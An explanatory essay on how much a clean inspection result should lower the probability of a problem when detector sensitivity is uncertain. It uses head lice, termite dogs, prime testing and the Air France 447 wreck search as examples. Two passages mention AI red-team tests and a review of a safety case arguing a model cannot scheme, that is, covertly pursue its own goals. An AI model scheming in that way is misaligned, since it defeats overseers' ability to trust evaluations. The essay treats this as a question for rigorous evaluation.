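# What a clean inspection shows when the chance of detection is unknown

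## How a clean result changes the probability of a problem

When people inspect a child's hair for lice, an engine disc for cracks, a herd for disease or an AI model for dangerous behaviour, a clean result can mean either that there is no problem or that the inspection missed it. How much the result should reassure them depends on how probable the problem was beforehand, how many of the possible hiding places the inspectors searched, and how often their method finds a problem in a place they do search. These numbers are easy to combine, but the last one, the detection rate, is usually the difficulty, because in many fields nobody has measured it, or people have measured it only on cases unlike the ones at hand.

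### A worked example: head lice

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a child has lice, and about one in ten children in the class has them. That 10% is the prior, the probability of a problem before the parent knows the inspection result. The posterior is the probability after accounting for that result.

The parent could part the hair and look, or wet it with conditioner and draw a fine comb through it. Jahnke and colleagues compared the two methods in *Accuracy of diagnosis of pediculosis capitis* (2009), on 304 pupils aged 6 to 12 in schools with lice outbreaks. Combing found live lice in 90.5% of the infested children. Looking at the temples, behind the ears and at the neck found them in 28.6%. These percentages are sensitivities. The sensitivity of an inspection is the probability that it reports a problem that is present, and the miss probability is one minus the sensitivity. Both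 figures are rough because only 21 children were infested, according to the trade magazine Infection Control Today. They are probably also a little high, because the study used only these two methods and would have counted a child as free of lice if both missed the lice.

Among 1,000 children like this one, 100 would have lice. With its sensitivity rounded to 90%, combing would find 90 of those cases and miss 10. If combing never raises a false alarm, all 900 children without lice would get a clean result. That makes 910 clean results, 10 of them wrong, so the posterior probability of lice is 10/910, or about 1.1%. Looking would miss 71 of the 100 cases, so the posterior would be 71/971, or a little over 7%.

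The general formula comes from the same count. Write p for the prior, s for the sensitivity and t for the specificity, which is the probability that an inspection reports nothing when there is no problem. A problem exists and goes unreported with probability p(1 − s). A clean result occurs without any problem with probability (1 − p)t. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, divides the probability of an unreported problem by the total probability of a clean result:

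posterior = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t]

### False alarms

Specificity can be imperfect even for an insect that is visible to the naked eye. Feldmeier (2010), in *Diagnosis of Head Lice Infestations*, describes 614 samples that people in the United States sent to a reference centre as suspected lice. Only 59% contained lice or eggs, and 35% contained dandruff or similar debris.

False alarms matter for clean results too, because a clean result from an inspector who guesses carries no information. If we set the posterior below p in the formula and cancel terms, we get 1 − s < t, or s > 1 − t. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a problem only if the sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate. This condition does not depend on the prior, except that no result can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1.

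Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* works through a batch of parts of which 0.3% are defective. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 0.03% of the parts that pass are defective. When the inspector tosses a coin instead, 0.3% of the parts that pass are defective, the same share as in the whole batch. A clean result can even raise the probability of a problem, for example from 10% to about 13% when sensitivity is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 40%.

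In many settings somebody checks the alarms, as when the parent puts the speck under a magnifying glass and sees that it is dandruff. The procedure as a whole then has a specificity close to 1, and the formula simplifies to p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). The simplification makes little difference, since at a specificity of 90% the combed child's posterior would be 1.2% instead of 1.1%. The parent may also dismiss a real louse as dandruff. Such mistakes lower the sensitivity of the whole procedure, so s should account for them.

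The same calculation is often easier in odds. The negative likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result if there is a problem, divided by its probability if there is none, or (1 − s)/t. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. For the combed child, prior odds of 1 to 9 times a ratio of 0.1 give posterior odds of 1 to 90, which is the same 1.1%. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives the ratio for AUDIT, a screening test for risky drinking, as 0.15/0.84, or 0.18. A negative result leaves one patient with an 11% probability of at-risk drinking and another with 5%, because their histories gave them different priors. The ratio measures only the inspection's effect on the odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and the closer it is to 0, the stronger the reassurance.

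### Searching only part of the head

Suppose instead that the child runs off when the parent has combed only 30% of the scalp, and that a child with lice has a single louse, equally likely to be anywhere on it. Coverage, c, is the probability that an existing problem lies in the part the inspectors searched, which here is 30%. The inspection misses an existing problem if the problem lies outside the searched part, with probability 1 − c, or if it lies inside and the comb misses it, with probability c(1 − s). These add up to 1 − cs, so the whole inspection finds an existing problem with probability cs. This probability is the effective sensitivity, and it replaces s in the formula.

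For the interrupted combing the effective sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, and the posterior is 0.073/0.973, about 7.5%. Full coverage gave 1.1%. A better comb would hardly help: a perfect one, used on the same 30% of the scalp, would leave 7.2%. Going on to comb 60% of the scalp with the ordinary comb would leave 4.9%. (A head with several lice is an easier target. If the child had five, scattered independently, and the partial combing had a 27% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one about 79% of the time.)

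The weighting in the definition matters because problems are rarely spread evenly. Lice prefer to glue their eggs to the hair at the temples, behind the ears and at the neck. In the school study, checking only those places detected 86.1% of past infestations, which had left only eggs or empty shells, so a small area gave high coverage. Inspection for live lice is limited mostly by what the examiner can see. Feldmeier cites sensitivities of 22% to 31% for visual inspection and calls it unacceptably weak even when the examiner checks the whole scalp.

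Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, consider a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Opening the right drawer always reveals the letter, so the effective sensitivity is the fraction of drawers searched. The probability that the letter is in the desk falls to 78% after one empty drawer, to 67% after four, and to 33% after seven, so the first half of the search lowers it by only 13 percentage points. The chance that the next drawer holds the letter rises from 10% at the start to 33% at the last drawer, which may explain why people find it hard to stop looking even as they become less confident that the letter is there.

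The following posteriors assume a specificity of 1.

| Prior | Effective sensitivity 10% | 27% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.73% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 47% | 42% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |

For rare problems, the posterior is roughly the prior times the chance of a miss, so a low posterior can come almost entirely from a low prior. In the top left cell, the probability of a problem is under 1% after the inspection, but it was 1% before, so the inspection barely changed it. Someone who starts out 90% sure of a problem should still put its probability at just under 50% after a search that would have found nine problems in ten finds nothing.

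### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" appears to deny all of this. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 quarrel over foreign boulders in England. One writer thought that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked where the supposed glacier had left its moraine, the debris piled up at its front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued the opposite way, writing that the sea could not have covered the land because it would have left traces in innumerable places and had not. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the slogan famous, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, applied it to Iraq's weapons.

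Taken literally, the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever someone has carried out a real test. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a short proof, which Strevens (2008) accepts in *Objective Evidence and Absence*. Suppose an expedition is more likely to find a certain fossil if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, which is the condition s > 1 − t in another form. The probabilities of finding and not finding the fossil add up to one in each case, so the expedition is less likely to come home without it if the hypothesis is true. Coming home without the fossil therefore counts against the hypothesis. By the same reasoning, any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it.

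In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) gives three conditions for the proof. The hypothesis must be uncertain to begin with, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take account of everything already known. Untouched snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by, but not if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. By the same reasoning, a failed search for signals from space is some evidence against intelligent life elsewhere, though Sagan thought otherwise.

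How much evidence a clean result provides can be calculated. *What if we find nothing?* (2025) does this for surveys of planets around other stars, on the generous assumption that each clean observation rules out the feature astronomers are looking for on that planet. After about 40 planets without a detection, every prior tested in the paper gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than 15% of such planets have the feature, which could still be a great many planets.

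The slogan does hold for people who have not looked. Stephens notes that if nobody has searched for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it has none. The sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are then both zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…’* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negative evidence, where a forensic scientist looked for a trace and did not observe it, from missing evidence, where no report exists. Even a careful search can be uninformative. In the paper's example, a woman says she spat on the man she accuses, but his T-shirt carries only his own DNA. If he wore that shirt all day, the finding favours him, with a likelihood ratio equal to the probability that her saliva would leave nothing to recover, but if he changed shirts straight after the incident, the finding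 is uninformative. If everyone instead agrees that an attacker spat on the woman and disputes only who it was, finding no foreign DNA on *her* shirt is neutral, because any attacker's saliva was equally likely to leave no trace.

The slogan also has a sound statistical use. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that a statistically non-significant result is not in itself evidence of no effect, because a conventional significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Halsey's remedies include the likelihood ratio.

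According to Strevens, Sober thinks the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" exaggerates, since absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from tests that try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. Suppose the model gives such answers to either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and 520 prompts produce none. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower (the likelihood ratio), so a person who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. If the two candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the same person would give the higher rate less than a 7% chance.

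Strevens prefers a different reading, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on inspections. Everyone can agree that failing to find a fossil counts against the creature's existence, but how much it counts depends on the probability of missing the fossil if the creature did exist. That probability depends on where the creature lived, how it died and what happened to the rock afterwards, and scientists have no agreed value for it. Finding a fossil, by contrast, proves that the creature existed, however unlikely the find was. Strevens concludes that the absence of a fossil is a subjective reason for doubt but not objective evidence, because without knowing how much it counts, nobody can tell whether the creature probably never existed or scientists have not looked nearly hard enough.

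Brewer answers this kind of worry by arguing that geologists do well to treat absences as evidence even when traces would probably have perished, because doing so pushes them to find out what destroys the traces. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not reduce the probability of a miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI. Google DeepMind had argued, largely from behavioural tests, that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. For each claim, the outside reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and they reported their answers in words such as "moderate confirmation", without numbers.

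Still, Strevens's conclusion seems too strong. People who cannot agree on a miss probability may agree on an upper limit for it. If they all accept that the expedition had at least an even chance of finding the fossil, they must all at least halve their odds that the creature existed.

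## When the sensitivity is itself uncertain

People who do not know a detector well can at least agree on an upper limit for its miss probability. Often they can say more, for instance that it probably works, or that it could be anything from useless to perfect. They can include such opinions in the calculation by giving the sensitivity a probability distribution.

Suppose the owner of a wooden house thinks there is a 20% chance of termites and hires a handler with a sniffer dog that nobody has ever tested. Whenever the dog barks, the handler opens the wall to look, so the specificity is 1. On the first visit the dog stays quiet. If its sensitivity were known to be s, the probability of that result in a house with termites would be 1 − s. When s is uncertain, the probability is 1 minus the mean of s, so only the mean sensitivity matters for a single inspection. A mean of 0.5 gives the owner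 a posterior of 11%, whether the dog is known to find half of all colonies, is equally likely to be perfect or useless, or is equally likely to have any sensitivity between 0 and 1.

### Ten visits by the same dog

The three dogs stop being equivalent once the handler brings them back. For a given s, a dog misses a colony on n separate visits with probability (1 − s)^n, and the owner now has to average that whole expression:

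posterior odds = prior odds × mean of (1 − s)^n

The mean of (1 − s)^n is at least (1 − mean s)^n, and for two or more visits it is strictly larger unless s is known exactly. For two visits, the gap is exactly the variance of s. A good dog would almost surely have found the colony after several visits, so nearly all of the remaining chance of a miss comes from the chance that the dog is poor. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove the inequality in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* for software faults that differ in how hard they are to find. The same algebra applies here, where the spread in s reflects the owner's uncertainty about the dog.

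If s is known to be 0.5, ten clean visits multiply the odds by 1/1024 and leave a posterior of about 0.02%. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, they multiply the odds by the mean of (1 − s)^10, which is 1/11, and leave a posterior of 2.2%, about 90 times higher. The factor for n visits is 1/(n + 1), so the owner of the untested dog would need 1,023 clean visits to be as confident as the owner of the dog with known sensitivity is after ten.

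| Clean visits | Sensitivity certainly 50% | Any sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally likely | 10% chance of a blind spot, otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.25% | 2.4% |

The problem is using the same dog each time. Ten untested dogs, each from a different kennel, would bring the figure back to 0.02% as long as their sensitivities were unrelated, because it is very unlikely that all ten would be poor detectors.

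### Blind spots

The last column of the table adds a blind spot, where the dog cannot smell anything. If there is a colony, it has a 10% chance of being behind a concrete slab that lets no scent through. Otherwise, the dog has a 50% chance of finding it on each visit. The probability of n misses if there is a colony is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n, which never falls below 0.1, so the posterior probability of a colony never falls below about 2.4%. In general, if an existing problem has probability b of being in the blind spot, the posterior never falls below pb/(pb + 1 − p).

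Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a floor of this kind in encryption software, which often has to check that a large number is prime. Each round of a common check, the Rabin–Miller test, exposes a non-prime number with probability at least 75%. A non-prime therefore survives k rounds with probability at most 4^−k, and 64 rounds meet the usual target of 2^−128. But a cosmic ray can flip a single bit of the program in the computer's memory, after which it may accept every number as prime. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this, p_f, at 2.6 × 10^−13 for code that has been in memory for a month. The real miss probability is then

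4^−k(1 − p_f) + p_f

and no number of rounds can push it below p_f, which is more than 2^80 times the target. From about the 21st round onwards, a broken program is a likelier cause of a miss than bad luck. Further rounds are nearly worthless at that point, but better memory is not. Even a simple error check on the memory ten times a second would bring the miss probability down to about 2^−108.

### A second method

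An eleventh clean visit by the dog would leave the owner's chance of having termites at about 2.5%. One clean result from a thermal camera that finds half of all colonies, including half of those behind concrete, would lower it to 1.2%.

Littlewood and colleagues give a general rule for when a change of method helps. The probability that two methods both miss a problem is the product of their average miss probabilities, plus the covariance between them. The covariance is positive if problems that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When one method is used twice, the covariance equals the variance of that method's miss probability across problems, so it cannot be negative. Even when the covariance between two different methods is positive, one round of each is less likely to miss a problem than two rounds of either, provided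 that the methods perform equally well when used twice and do not have identical weaknesses.

The paper's data come from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. By the paper's calculation from such rates, two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults, two rounds of testing 32.9%, and one round of each 17.9%. If the two methods' misses had been unrelated, one round of each would have left 21.7%. In the first program, the covariance between the two methods' misses was slightly positive, but one round of each would still leave fewer faults, 19.9% against 23.5% and 28.2% for two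 rounds of a single method.

These figures probably make the mixture look slightly better than it is, since the experimenters planted only faults that both methods could in principle find. Adding a second method does not help with a blind spot it shares with the first. Separate devices can also fail together, as the two locator beacons of Air France Flight 447 seem to have done.

### How clean results count against the detector

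The owner should expect the dog to stay quiet in a house without termites, but a dog that is bad at detecting termites may also stay quiet in a house that has them. Each clean visit should therefore make the owner more confident that the house has no termites and less confident in the dog's ability to find them.

If the dog's sensitivity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the house has termites, its expected sensitivity after n clean visits is 1/(n + 2), which is 33% after one visit and 8% after ten. If the house has no termites, the dog had nothing to find, so its expected sensitivity stays at 50%. The owner has to average these two figures, weighted by the probability of termites after the visits. For an owner who initially gave termites a 20% chance, one clean visit lowers the dog's expected sensitivity only from 50% to 48%, because the visit was probably clean because the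 house has no termites. An owner who has seen discarded wings on the windowsill and starts at 90% should lower the dog's expected sensitivity to 36% after one visit and 31% after ten, and should still give termites a 45% chance after the tenth. From the same ten visits, the first owner learns mainly about the house and the second mainly about the dog. Gunn and colleagues connect this with the Duhem–Quine thesis in philosophy, which holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, but always together with assumptions such as that the apparatus works.

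After a long run of clean results, further ones can raise the probability of termites. Suppose a healthy dog finds a colony on half of its visits, but also barks by mistake on 10% of visits to houses without termites. Suppose also that this dog has a 1% chance of having lost its sense of smell, in which case it never barks. If it stays quiet on every visit, the probability of termites falls from 20% to 0.75% after nine visits and then rises, to 1.9% after 20 visits and 14% after 50. By then a healthy dog would almost certainly have barked at something, so the owner should suspect that the dog cannot smell and that its silence is no evidence about termites. Checking each bark keeps false alarms from counting as evidence of termites, but they are still worth recording because they are evidence that the dog can smell.

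Gunn and colleagues describe the same reversal for positive reports. In their model of police line-ups, there is a 1% chance of a bias that makes witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%.

The obvious remedy is to test the detector on planted problems. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, analyse a search for an object that may not exist, using a sensor of unknown quality. Before starting, the searcher scatters dummies that give off the same signal as the object, and puts each one back after finding it. The number of dummies found helps the searcher judge whether an empty search is due to a poor sensor or to there being no object. In one numerical example, the object has an even chance of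 being there. Dummies cut the expected search time from 13.3 units to 4.3 if the searcher requires a 99.9% chance of finding the object when it is there, but only from 1.22 to 1.16 if 87% is enough.

Testing the dog on a few planted problems can make clean inspections much stronger evidence. If the handler hides three vials of live termites in the walls and the previously untested dog finds all three, ten clean visits leave a posterior of about 0.025% instead of 2.2%, almost as low as for the dog whose sensitivity is known to be 50%. But this test doesn't show how well the dog detects colonies behind concrete unless the handler hides a vial there.

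### Without any distribution

Treating every sensitivity as equally likely is a substantial assumption, and some people will refuse to make that or any other assumption about the sensitivity s. With no restriction on s, clean results from a detector without false alarms tell us only that the posterior is between 0 and the prior. That range is not much help unless people at least agree on a minimum sensitivity.

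It also helps to know only the mean. Since (1 − s)^n cannot exceed 1 − s, the factor for n clean results lies between (1 − mean s)^n and 1 − mean s. With a mean of 50%, ten clean visits leave the owner somewhere between 0.02% and 11%. The upper end belongs to the dog that is either perfect or useless, for which the last nine visits add nothing to the first. (Reliability engineers use worst cases of this kind for software that has run without failure.)

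Another approach is to start from the posterior that would be good enough, q, and ask what sensitivity would deliver it. For a single inspection without false alarms, the break-even sensitivity is

s = (p − q) / [p(1 − q)]

The owner needs an inspection with an effective sensitivity of 79% to lower the probability of a colony from 20% to 5%, and 96% to lower it to 1%. Ten visits could reach 1% with a sensitivity of only 28% each, if that figure held for every possible colony. But if more than about 4% of possible colonies are in a blind spot, no number of visits will reach 1%. The owner then only has to judge whether s is above 28% and whether the blind spot is smaller than 4%.

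### Estimating sensitivity without a perfect test

Measuring sensitivity directly requires cases where somebody knows the problem is present. Often the only way to know is to use another imperfect test, but comparing imperfect tests can be enough to estimate sensitivity. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 misprints, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader caught 10 of the first reader's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. The first caught 10 of the second's 15, which suggests 67%. These rates imply about 30 misprints in all, including five that neither reader found. The method works only if the tests find some problems, so ten clean visits to one house can't be used to estimate the dog's sensitivity this way. The estimate has to come from other houses.

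Medical tests also raise false alarms, which adds unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are still enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. The two tests sort each population into four groups, which gives three independent proportions per population and six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences (the shares of people with the disease). The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the tests err independently in people with the same true condition.

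Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, although the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. It is also a little lucky, because both tests were skin tests, and Hui and Walter recommend the independence assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

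With three tests, one population is enough. Pepe and Janes (2005) showed in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* that this calculation treats agreement between tests as accuracy, because under the independence assumption tests can agree more often than chance only if they all respond to the disease. If two tests agree because they make the same mistakes, both will look more accurate than they are. With three tests, there is no way to tell from the data whether this has happened, because estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven independent proportions.

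Pepe and Janes had an example in which the truth was available, with three hearing tests on 666 subjects. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, sets the estimates beside the true rates:

| Hearing test | Estimated miss probability | True miss probability | Estimated false-alarm rate | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% | 13% | 40% |
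| 2 | 24% | 38% | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 31% | 54% |

If a person has a 20% prior probability of hearing loss, a clean result on the first test lowers it to 12%, although the figure would seem to be 4%.

Spencer shows that errors in this direction are to be expected under fairly general conditions, because the calculation in effect divides people into the two groups that make the tests look most accurate. In another example, researchers asked University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different ways and checked the answers against the university's records. On two of the questions, about a quarter of the graduates who had received a D or an F did not report it, but comparing the three answers with each other put the share at 1% to 2%. Presumably many of the same people left it out both times, so their answers agreed.

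Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports, from simulations, that ignoring a shared influence on two tests generally causes little bias, even when the influence is moderate, and that adding a term for the correlation works well when there is bias. But the hearing tests and the survey answers show that the bias can be large, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will be. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found that the usual statistical checks have trouble detecting correlated errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues found in simulations that estimates improved substantially when the analysts knew which pairs of tests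 had correlated errors. When the analysts did not know, an automatic method did reasonably well if the correlations occurred only among people with the disease, but it often failed to converge in more complicated cases.

Information from outside the comparison helps most. Clarke and Jones, in *Bayesian Estimation for Diagnostic Testing of Biosecurity Risk Material*, looked for spores of myrtle rust, a plant disease, in dust from flowers, passengers and containers arriving in Australia. Two laboratories ran the same DNA test, so correlated errors were likely, and allowing for them generally lowered the estimated share of contaminated samples. The model had seven unknowns and only three independent pieces of data, so the researchers added experts' estimates of how common the spores were, and samples of known status that the laboratories tested blind. The known samples made a large difference.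 For the passenger samples, the 95% range for one laboratory's sensitivity was 62% to 91% when the model included the known samples and 21% to 91% when it didn't. However, both laboratories generally did worse on the real samples than on the known ones. The researchers had made the known samples by putting spores on clean filter paper, while the real ones contained dirt, which can interfere with the test.

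## The search for Air France Flight 447

When an airliner disappears over an ocean, the wreck certainly exists, so a search that finds nothing only makes it less likely to be in the area searched and more likely to be elsewhere. Searchers who overestimate how well their equipment detects wreckage may leave the right area without finding it.

Air France Flight 447 disappeared on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It automatically sent its last known position at 2:10 UTC and stopped sending messages about four minutes later. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, concluded that it must have hit the water within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that position, an area of more than 17,000 km². Aircraft and ships recovered no debris until 6 June. Three underwater searches in 2009 and 2010 then failed to find the wreck. A fourth found it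 in April 2011 after about a week, 12 km from the last known position and 3,900 m down. According to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), an underwater microphone had passed about 2 km from the wreck three weeks after the crash.

### The search map

In July 2010 the BEA asked the American company Metron to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given everything known about the crash and the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how Metron did it.

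A search map divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing the wreck. The analysts built their prior map from three scenarios. The first, weighted 35%, made every point in the circle equally likely. The second, also weighted 35%, was based on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft came down within 37 km of where the trouble began, so this scenario favoured the centre of the circle. The third, weighted 30%, used winds and currents to trace the floating bodies back to where they were at the time of the crash. The analysts chose the weights subjectively, after discussions with the BEA.

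Each failed search then changes the map. If d is the probability that the search would have found the wreck in a given cell, Bayes' theorem gives

new probability = old probability × (1 − d) / sum of the same product over all cells

Suppose a map has four cells, and a sonar search of cell A finds nothing. If a wreck were there, the search would have had a 90% chance of finding it.

| Cell | Before | Before × chance of a miss | After |
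|---|---|---|---|
| A (searched) | 40% | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 6% |
| B | 30% | 0.30 | 47% |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 31% |
| D | 10% | 0.10 | 16% |

The third column adds up to 0.64, and dividing by 0.64 makes the probabilities add up to one again. The three unsearched cells all rise by the same factor, although nobody has learned anything about them directly. Cell A would remain the best place to look only if the sonar's sensitivity were below 25%. (The real calculation used 75,000 random points instead of cells, but the rule was the same.)

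### The failed searches

For the first six days of the search, the analysts drifted each point on the map forward with the wind and current. They used US Coast Guard tables to estimate whether a passing aircraft would have spotted an object the size of a four-man raft. They doubted that a search as good as the tables implied would have found nothing for so long, so they gave a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. This limits its detection probability to 30% anywhere on the map.

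The analysts never put an underwater sensor's chance of detection above 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Their earlier conference paper, *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, also gives lower figures for difficult ground and a running total. The running total, in the last column of this table, is the effective sensitivity of all the underwater searches up to that point.

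| Search | Assumed detection probability where searched | Chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by then |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships, June 2009 | at most 30% | – |
| Listening for the beacons, June–July 2009 | 77%, or 38.5% after day 30 | 41% |
| Sonar south of the last known position, August 2009 | 90% | 45% |
| Sonar, mostly to the north and west, April–May 2010 | 90%, or 50% and 10% on difficult ground | 58% |

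The 2010 search began in a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had recommended. They had also run the currents backwards, and gave the wreck a 95% chance of being in the rectangle. Given that figure and a 90% chance that the sonar would detect the wreck if it was there, the rectangle still had a 66% chance of containing it after the sonar found nothing. Metron's analysts trusted the estimates of the currents much less. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone notes that the rectangle lay in a very low-probability region of Metron's own drift map. Keller, in *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (2015), blames the oceanographers' advice for a year's delay.

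A false alarm also took up part of the 2010 search. In May the French Navy announced that recordings from one of its submarines contained signals like those of the beacons. The BEA sent its ship to the spot, where it searched about 300 km² in six days and found nothing. The wreck turned out to be 74 km away. The towed microphones that had passed close to the wreck had made no recordings, so nobody could check afterwards for a faint signal.

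### Two beacons

Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to start sending out sound pulses when it touched water and continue for at least 30 days. Two ships towed underwater microphones along parallel lines through the search area. The analysts estimated that a microphone had a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 m on either side of its track.

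They also had to allow for the beacons breaking in the crash, and assumed that each had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two survived or failed independently, both would work with probability 0.64 and exactly one with probability 0.32. Two working beacons give the microphone two chances, so the probability of detecting at least one is

0.64 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92

But the beacons went through the same crash. If it always destroyed either both or neither, the second beacon would be no insurance against the loss of the first. The analysts treated such a pair as a single beacon, with a detection probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. (This is slightly pessimistic, since two surviving beacons would still give the microphone two chances, for a total of 0.79.) They didn't know which assumption was closer to the truth, so they gave independence a weight of one quarter and complete dependence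 three quarters:

0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77

Dependence has a larger effect on the chance that both beacons were dead, which is 4% if they fail independently and 20% if they fail together. The same weights give an average of 16%, which is most of the 23% chance of a miss. So if a microphone passed within range of the wreck and detected nothing, the analysts' figures imply about a 70% chance that both beacons were dead.

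If both beacons were dead, listening again would not have helped. By the BEA's reconstruction, one ship passed the wreck on 22 June and again on 23 June, and its microphone came within about 2,350 m and 2,000 m of one of the beacons. Given the microphone's height above the seabed, the horizontal distances were about 1.6 km and 1.1 km, so the wreck was within the assumed range both times. Stone and colleagues write that they multiplied a point's probability by 0.23 whenever a path came within range. If they counted each pass as a separate path, two silent passes would have multiplied it by only 0.05, which wrongly treats the beacons' condition on the second pass as independent of their condition on the first. With a 16% chance that both were dead throughout, the factor should never fall below 0.16.

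### The map without the beacons

The 77% already allowed for broken beacons, but the analysts still had doubts, so they drew a second map that assumed both beacons had failed and left out the listening search entirely. On that assumption, the chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by then fell from 58% to 29%. The centre of the circle, which the ships had covered with microphones but not with sonar, became much more prominent on the map.

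If searchers had listened for the beacons in cell A of the four-cell map and heard nothing, a detection probability of 77% would have lowered the probability of A from 40% to 13%, making it the least likely of the four cells. If the beacons were dead, A would still be at 40% and would be the best place to look.

The wreck lay in a high-probability area of the second map. On the main map, the analysts had lowered the probability of that area because of the listening search, but had not ruled it out. In *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), an article for the operations research society INFORMS, Stone says that the centre of the circle remained a high-probability area on both maps. The prior helps to explain why. Without the drift calculation, the other two scenarios made a point 12 km from the last known position about nine times as likely as one 45 km away. If the farther point was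 unsearched, a single silent pass over the nearer one, with a 77% chance of detection, would still leave the nearer point about twice as likely. Two such passes, treated as independent, would leave it about half as likely.

Keller says that the BEA chose the second map. The 2011 search started at the centre and left out areas that sonar had already covered, so the BEA in effect kept the clean results from the sonar and set aside those from the microphones. The search also used sonar, which can find a wreck whether or not its beacons work.

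Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together instead of giving the BEA two maps. Their published figures allow a rough joint calculation. Before the underwater searches, the chance that both beacons were dead was 16%. The chance that those searches would find nothing was 71% if the beacons were dead and 42% overall, so after all three had failed, the chance of dead beacons was 0.16 × 0.71/0.42, or about 27%. The main map was already supposed to include this possibility, through the 77%. A joint calculation would also have shown the BEA how likely dead beacons were, and would have accounted correctly for repeated passes.

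### Was 77% unreasonable?

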